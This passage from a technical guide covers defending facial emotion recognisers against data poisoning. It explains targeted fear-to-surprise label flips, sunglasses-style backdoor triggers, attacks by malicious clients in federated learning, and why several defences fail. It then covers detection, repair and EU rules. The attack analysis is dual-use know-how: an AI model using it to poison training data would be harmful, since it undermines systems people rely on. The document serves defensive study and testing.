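| NLA, 2025 | 88.83% | 87.60% | 86.71% | 70.27% |

Methods have improved less since 2022 than the published figures suggest. NLA's lead over LA-Net at 10% noise is 0.08 points, less than the variation between NLA's own training runs. With noisy labels, the NLA paper's figures for ordinary training and EAC are identical to those in *Learn From All*, the EAC paper, so NLA was probably trained on a different set of wrong labels. Without added noise, NLA reached 89.93% overall, while *Learn From All* reports 89.99% for EAC, nearly a point higher than the NLA paper's figure for EAC.

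The fear column matters more for defence. EAC raised overall accuracy but recognised only 45 of the 74 fear images, compared with 44 for ordinary training and 52 for NLA.

*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) still lists the Self-Cure Network, Relative Uncertainty Learning and EAC among the main approaches. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a different approach, which is to train on the full distribution of annotators' votes. Votes from a language model are a poor substitute, because research cited in the same paper found that they don't reproduce the pattern of human disagreement.

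### Random errors and directed flips

In all these tests, the researchers pick 10%, 20% or 30% of the training images at random and give each one a different random label. This noise resembles an untargeted attack. A targeted attack on fear changes the data in almost the opposite way.

At 30% random noise, about 84 of RAF-DB's 281 fear images lose their label, but only about 14 of them become "surprise". Meanwhile, about 600 images of other emotions gain the label "fear", roughly three for every fear image that keeps it. Directed flips of 112 fear images to "surprise" leave only 169 images labeled "fear", but those labels are as reliable as before. Good results on random noise therefore show that a method can handle many wrong "fear" labels, but not that it can handle the loss of many correct ones to a single class.

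Some methods would probably do little against directed flips. Zhang, Wang and Deng relabel a doubtful face when another emotion's probability exceeds that of the given label by more than 0.2. After 112 flips, an ideal learner gives even the most obvious fear face a probability of 0.60 for fear and 0.40 for surprise, so the gap never exceeds 0.2 and the rule corrects none of the false labels. The rule could even extend the attack by changing correct labels. A face with a true 60% chance of showing fear now gets 0.36 for fear and 0.64 for surprise, so the rule may change a correct "fear" label to "surprise".

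NLA has a related weakness. Suppose an attacker labels a fearful face "surprise", and the model assigns a probability of 0.48 to surprise and 0.42 to fear. Because these are close, NLA treats the face as ambiguous and gives it nearly the largest weight.

Other methods replace cross-entropy with a loss that has an upper limit, so that one wrong label can't dominate training. A simple example is $1-q$, where $q$ is the model's probability for the given label. Under this loss, each face pushes up the score of its labelled emotion in proportion to $q(1-q)$. This is about 0.01 for a smile labelled "surprise" with $q = 0.01$, and about 0.25, or 25 times as much, for the fear face with $q = 0.48$. The loss therefore protects better against absurd labels than against the plausible ones that an attacker who knows emotion data would choose.

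None of the studies discussed here measures these methods against directed emotion flips. The methods are still worth using for ordinary label noise, but a developer should repeat the private fear-to-surprise test with each candidate method and compare recall for fear.

### Why a backdoor can pass as clean data

Methods that give less weight to hard examples can miss backdoors, because examples containing the trigger are often easy to learn. In the earlier sunglasses example, the network can link the trigger to "happiness" within a few passes through the data. The poisoned faces then have a low loss, so these methods treat them as the most reliable examples.

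Relabelling can then make the poisoning worse. Once the model links sunglasses to happiness, the "fear" label on a photo of a frightened person wearing real sunglasses seems wrong, and the method may change it to "happiness".

EAC may not help either. Sunglasses look much the same in a mirror, so a network that relies on them can produce matching attention maps for the original and mirrored pictures. The random covering sometimes hides the trigger but leaves it visible in many copies.

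Anti-Backdoor Learning, which Yige Li and co-authors introduced in 2021, uses this early fitting to find the poison. In the first phase, training minimises the following quantity for each image $i$ with cross-entropy loss $L_i$:

$$\operatorname{sign}(L_i - \gamma)\, L_i$$

In the first phase, training lowers an image's loss when it is above the threshold $\gamma$ and raises it when it is below. The loss on ordinary images should therefore stay near $\gamma$, while the loss on triggered images tends to end up lower because the network fits them more easily. The developer then sets aside a small share of images with the lowest losses. In the second phase, training lowers the loss on the remaining images and raises it on those set aside, so the network unlearns the link between trigger and label.

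The method was tested on everyday objects and traffic signs, not emotions. In emotion data, broad grins are also easy to fit. If a developer set aside 1% of the RAF-DB training set, that would be 123 images. If an attacker had added 57 faces with drawn-on glasses and the method found them all, the other 66 images would probably be obvious happy faces, and raising their loss could damage recall for happiness. Someone should look at the images before the second phase begins.

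The method also depends on the network learning the trigger quickly. Faint triggers and clean-label backdoors may take longer to learn, so the images with the lowest losses might all be clean. If the backdoor came with a tampered encoder, the developer's images contain no trigger to find.

### A vote among separately trained models

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, limits the influence of every training image without trying to identify the poisoned ones. The developer divides the training set into parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each part, and combines the models' predictions for each new face by vote. Because each training image belongs to only one part, changing it can alter only one vote.

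Suppose the leading emotion gets $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$. In the worst case, each changed image moves one vote from the leader to the runner-up, so $r$ changes can't alter the answer as long as

$$n_1 - r > n_2 + r$$

Suppose 100 models vote on a frightened face, with 58 votes for fear, 31 for surprise and 11 for other emotions. Thirteen changed training images could at most narrow the vote to 45 to 44, so fear would still win. A fourteenth could make surprise win by 45 to 44. The guarantee covers false labels, clean-label poisons and backdoors because it holds however a changed image affects its model.

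This guarantee holds only if each changed image stays in its original part. If the developer assigns images to parts by a hash of their pixels, editing an image can move it to another part, which affects two models. The same vote is then guaranteed against only six edited images. All the models must also start from an encoder the attacker couldn't alter, since an altered one could cause errors in all 100 models at once. The guarantee is only that the attack won't change the answer, which may already have been wrong.

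The main drawback for emotion recognition is that each model trains on very few examples of rare emotions. The table shows the RAF-DB training set divided into different numbers of parts. The last column gives the guarantee for a unanimous vote, which is the best case.

| Models | Training images per model | Fear images per model | Most changed images a vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,227 | 28 | 4 |
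| 25 | 491 | 11 | 12 |
| 50 | 245 | 6 | 24 |
| 100 | 123 | 3 | 49 |
| 225 | 55 | 1 | 112 |

With 100 models, each has about three fear images, and if the division is random, about six will have none. Few models would learn fear well, so they are unlikely to vote for it unanimously. A guarantee against all 112 flips would require at least 225 models, with about one fear image each. The method may resist more poisoning than the guarantee covers, but that has to be measured.

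If the attacker can change only labels, each model can train on all the images without their labels, plus the labels in its own part of the data. This semi-supervised training works with few labels, but splitting the data among many models usually leaves too few for each. The smallest setting in *Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition based on Dynamic Threshold and Negative Learning* (2026) has 100 labelled RAF-DB faces, of which 10 show fear. A vote among 10 or 25 models is therefore more realistic for emotion data. It would protect against a dishonest user who adds a few images, but not against an insider who can change a hundred images.

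### When the faces stay on users' phones

Federated learning divides the data too, but it combines everything into one model. In each round, the server sends the current model to some of the users. Their phones train it on their own photographs and send back an update $g_i$, the change in the model's weights. In the simplest version, the server adds the average of the $n$ updates to the model's weights $\theta$:

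$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

A malicious user only has to change labels on one phone, where the server can't run most of the screening checks. Many systems also give more weight to users with more data, and *Federated Learning, Mobile Emotion Recognition, and Client-Side Data Quality* warns that this can favour people who supply many poor labels. Limiting how many photographs count per user would reduce the problem.

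The best-known experiments are in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, by Tolpegin and co-authors. They divided CIFAR-10 among 50 simulated users and picked five users in each of 200 training rounds. The malicious users labelled all their dog images "cat". Each reported result is an average of ten repetitions.

| Malicious users | Recall for dogs |
|---|---|
| None | 69.2% |
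| 1 of 50 | 69.2% |
| 2 of 50 | 66.0% |
| 5 of 50 | 61.3% |
| 10 of 50 | 43.8% |
| 15 of 50 | 19.7% |
| 20 of 50 | 0% |

When recall for dogs reached zero, overall accuracy had fallen only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The damage didn't clearly depend on how similar the two classes were. The clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats but only 16 aeroplanes for birds. With 20 malicious users, however, recall fell by similar amounts, 69 points for dogs and 73 for aeroplanes. Fear may therefore be vulnerable even when its labels are flipped to an emotion that recognisers rarely confuse with it.

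If the malicious users stopped early, later updates from honest users could repair the model. The attack did the most harm when malicious users took part often in the final rounds, so a developer should watch those rounds most closely.

### Finding attackers from their updates

Tolpegin and co-authors also showed how a server might find the malicious users. The server takes the part of each update that concerns one class in the model's last layer and reduces it, using principal component analysis, to a few numbers that capture most of the variation. In their tests, with 2% to 20% of users malicious, the honest and malicious updates formed clearly separate groups.

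The groups separate because flipping a label reverses the direction in which an image pushes the two classes' scores. But honest updates were alike in these tests because every user had a random sample of the same data, whereas the images on real phones show different mixtures of emotions.

An honest user might have 50 labelled photographs, all of smiles. If the model gives fear a probability of 0.01 on each smile, the phone's total push on the fear score is −0.50, because no photograph pushes it up. A second honest user has 48 smiles and two frightened faces, and the model gives fear a probability of 0.50 on each frightened face. That phone's total push is +0.52. If an attacker has the same photographs as the second user but labels the two frightened faces "surprise", the total is −1.48. A check on the fear score might flag both the attacker and the user with only smiles, because both totals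 are negative.

The server could look for updates that both lower the model's output for fear and raise it for surprise. This check would not flag the smiling user, but it might still flag someone whose photographs come from a surprise party.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, used handwritten digits to test how such differences between users' data affect defences. Five of 20 users labelled their fives as eights. Existing defences worked when every user had the same mixture of digits, but failed when each user had mostly one digit.

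*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) compared more defences, with 40% of users malicious. The table gives overall accuracy on CIFAR-10. The test with uneven data also had fewer users in total, so the mixture of data is not the only difference between the two columns.

| Method | Similar data on every phone | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Median | 63.9% | 60.9% |
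| Trimmed mean | 63.8% | 59.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.9% | 44.1% |
| Tolpegin and co-authors' detection | 70.3% | 53.6% |
| AntiFLipper | 70.1% | 68.2% |

Detection from updates dropped from the best result to barely above the plain average. Another defence, FoolsGold, treats very similar updates as the work of one attacker with several accounts. On digits it scored only 3.6% with uneven data, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to honest users with skewed data. Skewed data can't be the whole explanation, because FoolsGold scored even lower, 0.4%, when every user's data were alike.

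AntiFLipper asks each phone to measure how well the current model matches its own labels. The server then raises or lowers its trust in user $j$ by

$$\alpha\,(\text{average accuracy} - \text{accuracy}_j)^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly trust changes, and excludes users whose trust stays low. On emotion data, this would reverse the earlier problem. Ordinary training in the NLA paper recognised 95% of happy faces but only 59% of fearful ones, so a user who mostly smiles would gain trust, and an honest user with many frightened faces would lose it. An attacker who can alter the app could also simply report a high accuracy.

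Ovi and Gangopadhyay (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, run confident learning on each device before training to find mislabelled examples. In tests on images and audio, it found them with over 85% accuracy, but it stopped working when too many labels were false. The check protects honest users whose data someone else has corrupted, but a malicious user can skip it. It also needs several examples of each emotion on each phone, because the model has to predict labels for images it hasn't trained on. In case this check fails, Ovi and Gangopadhyay add a second one on the server, which clusters each local model's activations by class.

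### Robust averaging and the dispute over new rules

Robust averaging limits the effect of extreme updates without identifying malicious participants. For each model weight, the median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates and keeps only the one closest to its neighbours.

Suppose five phones send changes of +0.2, +0.3, +0.1, +0.2 and −3.0 for one weight. The plain average is −0.44, so one phone has reversed the direction of the update. The median is +0.2, and the trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values, is +0.17.

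The same rules can keep the model from learning a rare emotion even when nobody is attacking. If four phones hold no frightened faces and each send −0.1 for the fear score, while a fifth holds several and sends +0.9, the plain average is +0.1. The median and the trimmed mean are both −0.1, so the only phone with frightened faces has no effect on the result.

In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues argue that new rules aren't needed to make training Byzantine-robust, meaning able to tolerate participants who send arbitrary updates. They argue that malicious updates are hard to spot because honest users' updates also differ from one another. Their server therefore picks the update furthest from the extremes, adds several copies of it, and applies the ordinary median or trimmed mean. They report better results than existing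 robust methods across six datasets and 12 attacks. For emotion data, however, extra copies of a typical update would further reduce the influence of the few users whose data include frightened faces.

AntiFLipper, published later in 2025, is a new rule, and its results suggest that the ordinary median and trimmed mean can be improved. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the comparison in the table omits the version with added copies.

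Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, are more pessimistic about existing defences. Their attack got past eight defences on six datasets, using compromised devices that alter the updates directly without communicating with each other. This is model poisoning, which requires control of the app's software as well as its labels. The researchers describe data poisoning as only minimally effective at reducing a federated model's accuracy. That is compatible with the results on dogs and cats, where overall accuracy fell by 4 points while one class disappeared.

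According to earlier research, a successful attack needs about 20% of the devices. That would be 200,000 phones in a service with a million users, or ten in a pilot with 50. Someone who can open accounts freely may need only one phone.

A server can handle differences between users by testing their updates on trusted data. Li, Chen and colleagues keep a clean set on the server with equal numbers of examples from each class. They find the classes where the shared model is weakest, score each user's model mainly on those, and average only the highest-scoring updates. If fear were the weakest class, an update that made the model worse at recognizing it would score badly. A user with no frightened faces might also score badly, but the server would discard only that round's update.

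Fang and colleagues object that a server's operator rarely knows what users' data look like, and that holding such data could violate users' privacy. The privacy objection is weaker for emotion recognition, because a developer can use public or licensed faces instead of users' photographs. The first objection still applies, because labelling conventions differ so much between emotion datasets. Some federated systems encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum. This protects users but prevents the server from scoring, trimming or comparing individual updates.

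## Testing and repairing a trained emotion recogniser

Some poison can survive both screening and robust training, so a developer also has to test the finished model. Most published work on finding triggers and repairing models used identity recognition or general images, so applying its results to emotion labels is an inference.

### The acceptance test

The developer should test the recogniser on faces collected separately from the training data, labelled by different annotators and kept away from anyone who supplies training data. These faces should resemble those the product will be used on, since Jamróz and colleagues' best recogniser lost 43 points of accuracy when moved from one dataset to another.

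Several people should label each test face. The developer should keep both the faces on which they all agree and those on which they don't, and report results for the two groups separately. Testing only on the agreed faces could hide an attack that, like the 112 label flips described earlier, makes an ideal learner misclassify only ambiguous faces.

The main results are recall for each emotion and the confusion matrix, both for the whole test set and for each demographic group. The developer should compare them, over several training runs, with the results of a reference model that has the same design but was trained only on trusted data. The reference model may be less accurate overall because trusted data are scarce, so the pattern of errors across emotions matters more than overall accuracy. If the suspect model does better on six emotions but worse on fear, and labels the missed fear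 faces "surprise", the developer should check its training data again.

### How many frightened faces are enough

If recall for fear falls from 60% to 45% on the RAF-DB test set, the classifier misses about 11 more of the 74 fear images, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points.

Recall itself is uncertain with so few images. For a recall $R$ measured on $n$ images, the 95% margin is roughly

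$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

For 60% on 74 images, this is 11 points, so the true recall could plausibly lie anywhere between 49% and 71%.

Testing both models on the same faces gives a sharper comparison, because it counts only the faces that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the reference model alone is right on 15 fear faces and the suspect model alone is right on 4. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. With a split of 26 to 15, the net loss would still be 11 faces, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

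The table shows how many fear images a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The third column assumes that exactly one of the two models is right on a quarter of the fear faces.

| Fall in fear recall | Change in overall accuracy on RAF-DB | Fear images, same faces for both models | Fear images per model, different faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.4 points | 85 | 173 |
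| 10 points | 0.2 points | 194 | 388 |
| 5 points | 0.1 points | 783 | 1,534 |

With RAF-DB's 74 fear images, the same-faces test would miss a 15-point fall about a quarter of the time and a 5-point fall about 86% of the time.

A test set with RAF-DB's mix of emotions would need about 8,000 faces to include 194 fear images. A balanced set with 200 faces for each of the seven emotions needs only 1,400. Overall accuracy on the balanced set won't match accuracy in use, where some emotions are much more common, unless the developer weights each emotion's recall by how often that emotion occurs in use.

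Comparing results by group requires even more faces. If the 200 fear images divide equally among four groups, each has 50, and the margin of error on a recall of 60% grows to 14 percentage points. Testing seven emotions in four groups also means making 28 comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean model would fail at least one 76% of the time. The developer should repeat any failed comparison on new faces before treating it as evidence of poisoning.

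### Reconstructing a small trigger

A model with a backdoor can pass the acceptance test because the test faces don't carry the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for the trigger by trying to rebuild it. The method assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's label, so changing an image enough to get that label takes a much smaller change than getting any other.

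1. For one label, find the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to more than 99% of clean images.
2. Repeat the search for every other label.
3. Flag any label whose pattern is unusually small.

The search adjusts a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of image $x$:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta, \qquad \min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

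The loss $\ell$ is low when the model $f$ gives the altered image the label $y_t$, and the second term is low when the mask covers little of the image. If $s_k$ is the mask size for label $k$, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_k - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. An index above 2 for a small pattern counts as a sign of a backdoor. In one run on a traffic-sign model with a backdoor, the median size was 64.5, the denominator was 13.2 and the smallest pattern was 16.1, which gives an index of 3.65.

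Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, four of which recognised faces. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models stayed below 2. The search also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels in one face model.

A recogniser with seven emotions gives the method only seven sizes to compare. Even if the sizes followed a normal distribution with a known spread, at least one would fall below the threshold on a clean model about 15% of the time. Estimating the spread from seven numbers makes the index even less reliable. Running the same search on several trusted models would show which emotions are naturally easy to reach. This is practical, because the search took about 15 seconds per label on one of the face models.

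The method assumes that the trigger is small and works on nearly any face, and that only a minority of labels are targets. In the traffic-sign model, the search failed to detect a white square that covered more than about 19% of the image. Finding a trigger that works only on frightened faces requires a separate search for each pair of original and target emotions, 42 in all. Wang and colleagues tried this pairwise search on a digit recogniser with one such backdoor and found it.

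Real objects used as triggers were much harder to detect. On the earlier face recognisers trained with ten volunteers and everyday objects, the search flagged six in ten models triggered by dot stickers, one in ten triggered by sunglasses and none triggered by bandanas or tattoos. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues found that the pattern the search rebuilt for one nearly invisible trigger did not change the model's answers. A negative result is therefore evidence against a small, fixed pattern that forces one emotion on most faces, but it does little to rule out triggers such as glasses, makeup or a filter that changes the whole picture.

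### Trying on accessories

Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, search for wearable objects that could act as backdoor triggers. Their method first rebuilds a rough trigger pattern for each label, using clean images and a penalty that discourages scattered pixels. It then compares the pattern with pictures of sunglasses, hats, masks, fake moustaches and bow ties. It places each object where it best matches the pattern and ranks the objects by how often they make the network output that label.

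The method was tested on 50 identity recognisers, each trained with a different accessory as its trigger. Its top five candidates included an object of the right type and colour 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search that pasted each object at many positions and sizes. Adding 101 unrelated objects to the collection lowered the rates to 68% for the method and 38% for the brute-force search. When a backdoor needed two objects at once, the method identified the right ones for only 20% of models, but the objects it chose still activated the backdoor 89% of the time on average.

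These figures assume that a backdoor exists and that the tester knows the attacker's label. Deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all is harder. Raj and colleagues report a detection rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 50% in a test on ten clean and ten backdoored networks. They suggest that some false alarms come from accidental links between an object and a label.

If one model in ten had such a backdoor, only 17% of alarms would be correct at those error rates, but a model that passed would have about a 1% chance of containing one. The 1% figure applies only to objects like those in the collection, and it is a rough estimate because it is based on 20 networks.

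An emotion recogniser would probably raise many false alarms too, because people in sunglasses may smile more often in the training photographs. The developer should also try each object on the reference model and look for a large difference between the two models. The collection should also include the thick eyebrows, red lips and beards that worked as triggers in FIDA, drawn to fit each face. Hats and bow ties matter less if the product crops them out.

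### Asking vision-language models

In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) inspected images instead of the model. They used five commercial vision-language models to check each picture for anything suspicious, such as a sticker, unnatural makeup or digitally inserted glasses, and flagged the picture if at least three detected something.

They tried this on 100 pictures from each of three datasets, two of faces and one of general objects. The vote caught all 37 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged between 1% and 6% of the clean ones. With only 37 poisoned pictures, the true miss rate could still be about 8%. The question also listed lipstick and similar makeup as examples, and one of the two attacks used makeup. The vote helped because single models were unreliable, and one missed all ten poisoned pictures in the set of general objects.

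The check depends on the trigger leaving something in the picture that a vision-language model can notice. A negative result shows only that most of the five models flagged nothing odd. The check cannot show that a finished model is clean, because the developer may not have the pictures that poisoned it, and there may be none if the poisoning came through a tampered encoder. The check could also run on faces submitted to the product, as could the detectors that failed against FIDA, but users may object to having their faces sent to five outside companies.

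Wahida and colleagues also report correcting every poisoned picture. Their procedure adjusts the pixels until a classifier trained only on clean data gives the true label. An emotion product couldn't use this procedure on live faces, because it requires already knowing the true emotion, which the product is meant to identify.

### Responding to suspected poisoning

A failed comparison, a suspicious trigger or a series of similar complaints should start an investigation. The developer first stops automatic retraining and returns to an earlier trusted version if there is one. Before deleting or correcting anything, the developer should store hashed copies of the model, encoder, training data, labels, code, random seeds and logs, because nobody can later establish which images caused the fault without them.

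The next step is to trace suspect images to an account, annotator, website or supplier. If that source controlled only the labels, the developer can keep the images and have other people relabel them. If it also controlled the images, deleting everything it supplied is safer than deleting only the images a detector flagged. In the phone-app example, deleting all 40 corrections from the suspect account would remove 10% of the fear images.

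Deleting only some of the poisoned examples can fail even if the developer then retrains from scratch. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel and co-authors manipulated 1% of a training set, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples didn't remove the harm. In the RAF-DB training set, 1% is 123 images, so finding 98 of them would leave 25. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) note that the new model learns the trigger from any poison left unidentified. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) therefore does not treat simple retraining as the gold standard when some of the poison remains unknown.

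Retraining is still the best first choice when the source of the poisoning is known. Emotion datasets are small by current standards, so retraining usually takes only modest compute. The new model must also start from a trusted encoder.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

A developer who has only the finished model and a small set of trusted faces can fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train it on those faces. This may not remove the backdoor. In the earlier sunglasses equation, $u$ is 0 for a face without sunglasses, so training on that face never changes the weight $v_{\text{happiness}}$ that links sunglasses to happiness. In a real network, the trigger shares weights with other features, so training on clean faces can still weaken the backdoor.

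Wang and colleagues found that training backdoored models for one pass over a clean sample of the training data did little to weaken the backdoors. The attack success rate stayed above 93% for the four models whose backdoors came from poisoned training data. They then added the rebuilt trigger to a fifth of the sample and kept the correct labels, which sets $u$ to 1 on faces with true labels and so pushes the unwanted weight down. On two face recognisers, this cut the success rate from 97% to between 6% and 7%, with no loss of accuracy.

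Yu and colleagues got much better results with ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for two backdoors, a visible patch and a slight warping of the image. Fine-pruning removes parts of the network that clean images rarely activate and then fine-tunes the rest. The last column shows how often the model gave triggered images their true label.

| Backdoor and repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Triggered images labelled correctly |
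|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, no repair | 77.1% | 94.9% | 4.3% |
| Patch, fine-tuning | 78.4% | 3.5% | 75.4% |
| Patch, fine-pruning | 70.2% | 2.4% | 24.2% |
| Patch, Neural Cleanse repair | 48.9% | 0.1% | 19.0% |
| Warping, no repair | 78.0% | 99.4% | 0.5% |
| Warping, fine-tuning | 78.3% | 9.0% | 48.8% |
| Warping, fine-pruning | 70.6% | 2.0% | 19.4% |
| Warping, Neural Cleanse repair | 50.5% | 1.9% | 32.6% |

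The length and strength of the fine-tuning may explain the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. Fine-tuning was less dependable than it appears in the table. When Yu and colleagues added random noise to a quarter of the images, the warping backdoor still succeeded 63% of the time after fine-tuning.

After fine-pruning, the model labelled only 24% of the patched images correctly, so most of them got a different wrong label. Attack success rate does not count these errors, and on that measure alone the other two repairs would look better than fine-tuning. An emotion recogniser would still be faulty if it stopped labelling frightened people in sunglasses as happy and labelled them as angry instead.

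Wang and colleagues pruned the network units that responded most to the rebuilt trigger. In one face model, removing 30% of the units in a late layer cut the rebuilt trigger's success rate to 10%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87% of the time. A developer who didn't know the original trigger would have thought the repair had worked. The retest should therefore include any suspicious accessory or pattern found in the training images.

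### Does unlearning remove the poison?

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain examples, with less computation than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on image classifiers using CIFAR-10 and on a language model using film reviews. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the original training compute. None matched retraining across all the attacks.

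Results depended on the attack. The largest attack on overall accuracy used 1,250 poisoned images and lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the remaining images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. The same method typically failed against poisons aimed at particular images. Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poisoned examples, reduced some effects of the targeted poisons but left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing after the attack on overall accuracy.

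Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons: poison moves the model's weights further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that training on clean images hardly affects. Their experiments on simple linear models support both explanations.

Common tests of unlearning made most of the methods look successful, so the researchers devised a stricter one. They added random noise $\xi$, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, to some training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they computed the gradient $g$, which shows how the loss changes with each pixel of the original image, and measured its alignment with the noise:

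$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}$$

If the model has forgotten the noisy images, these values average zero. A developer could use this test to check an unlearning method on a private copy before relying on it.

*MUBox* (2025) also found that success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack. When the number of flipped labels in CIFAR-10 rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer maintain the model's accuracy. These tests assumed that the developer had identified the poisoned data.

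Selective Synaptic Dampening has had more encouraging results. It weakens the weights that matter much more for the known poison than for the other data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a patch backdoor when the developer knew only 10% of the poisoned images. Schoepf and Foster used a modified version to reduce the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. The original was one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, and it didn't fully remove their subtler poisons even when every poisoned example was identified. A visible patch may be easier to isolate in the weights.

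A buyer of a finished model may not have any of its training data. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair that uses a small set of newly made examples of the suspected corruption to estimate how it changed the model's weights, then subtracts that change. The paper reports nearly eliminating backdoors with little loss of accuracy, and recovering much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. The buyer still has to guess the type of corruption correctly.

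Unlearning is a poor fit for flipped fear labels because the images are real fear faces, and weakening the weights the model uses to classify them could also damage its recognition of fear. Correcting the labels and retraining keeps the faces in the training set. After any repair, the developer should repeat the acceptance test and the trigger search, preferably with some new faces so that the repair isn't tuned to the old ones.

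### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned their use to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A product that infers fear from the faces of employed lorry drivers would therefore need a medical or safety purpose.

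Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies permitted emotion recognition systems as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data (data poisoning) or pretrained components (model poisoning). The article sets no maximum poisoning rate and prescribes no test. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance on specific groups.

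The high-risk duties were due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The postponement doesn't affect the ban on workplace and educational uses.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a voluntary taxonomy of attacks published in 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides poisoning into four types. Availability poisoning worsens a model's overall performance, targeted poisoning changes its answers on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning trains it to respond to a trigger. Model poisoning alters the model itself, for example through a tampered encoder or a malicious update in federated learning. Changing fear labels to surprise falls between the first two types because it damages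 one whole class. A developer who uses the taxonomy as a checklist should add an entry for each pair of emotions the product must not confuse.
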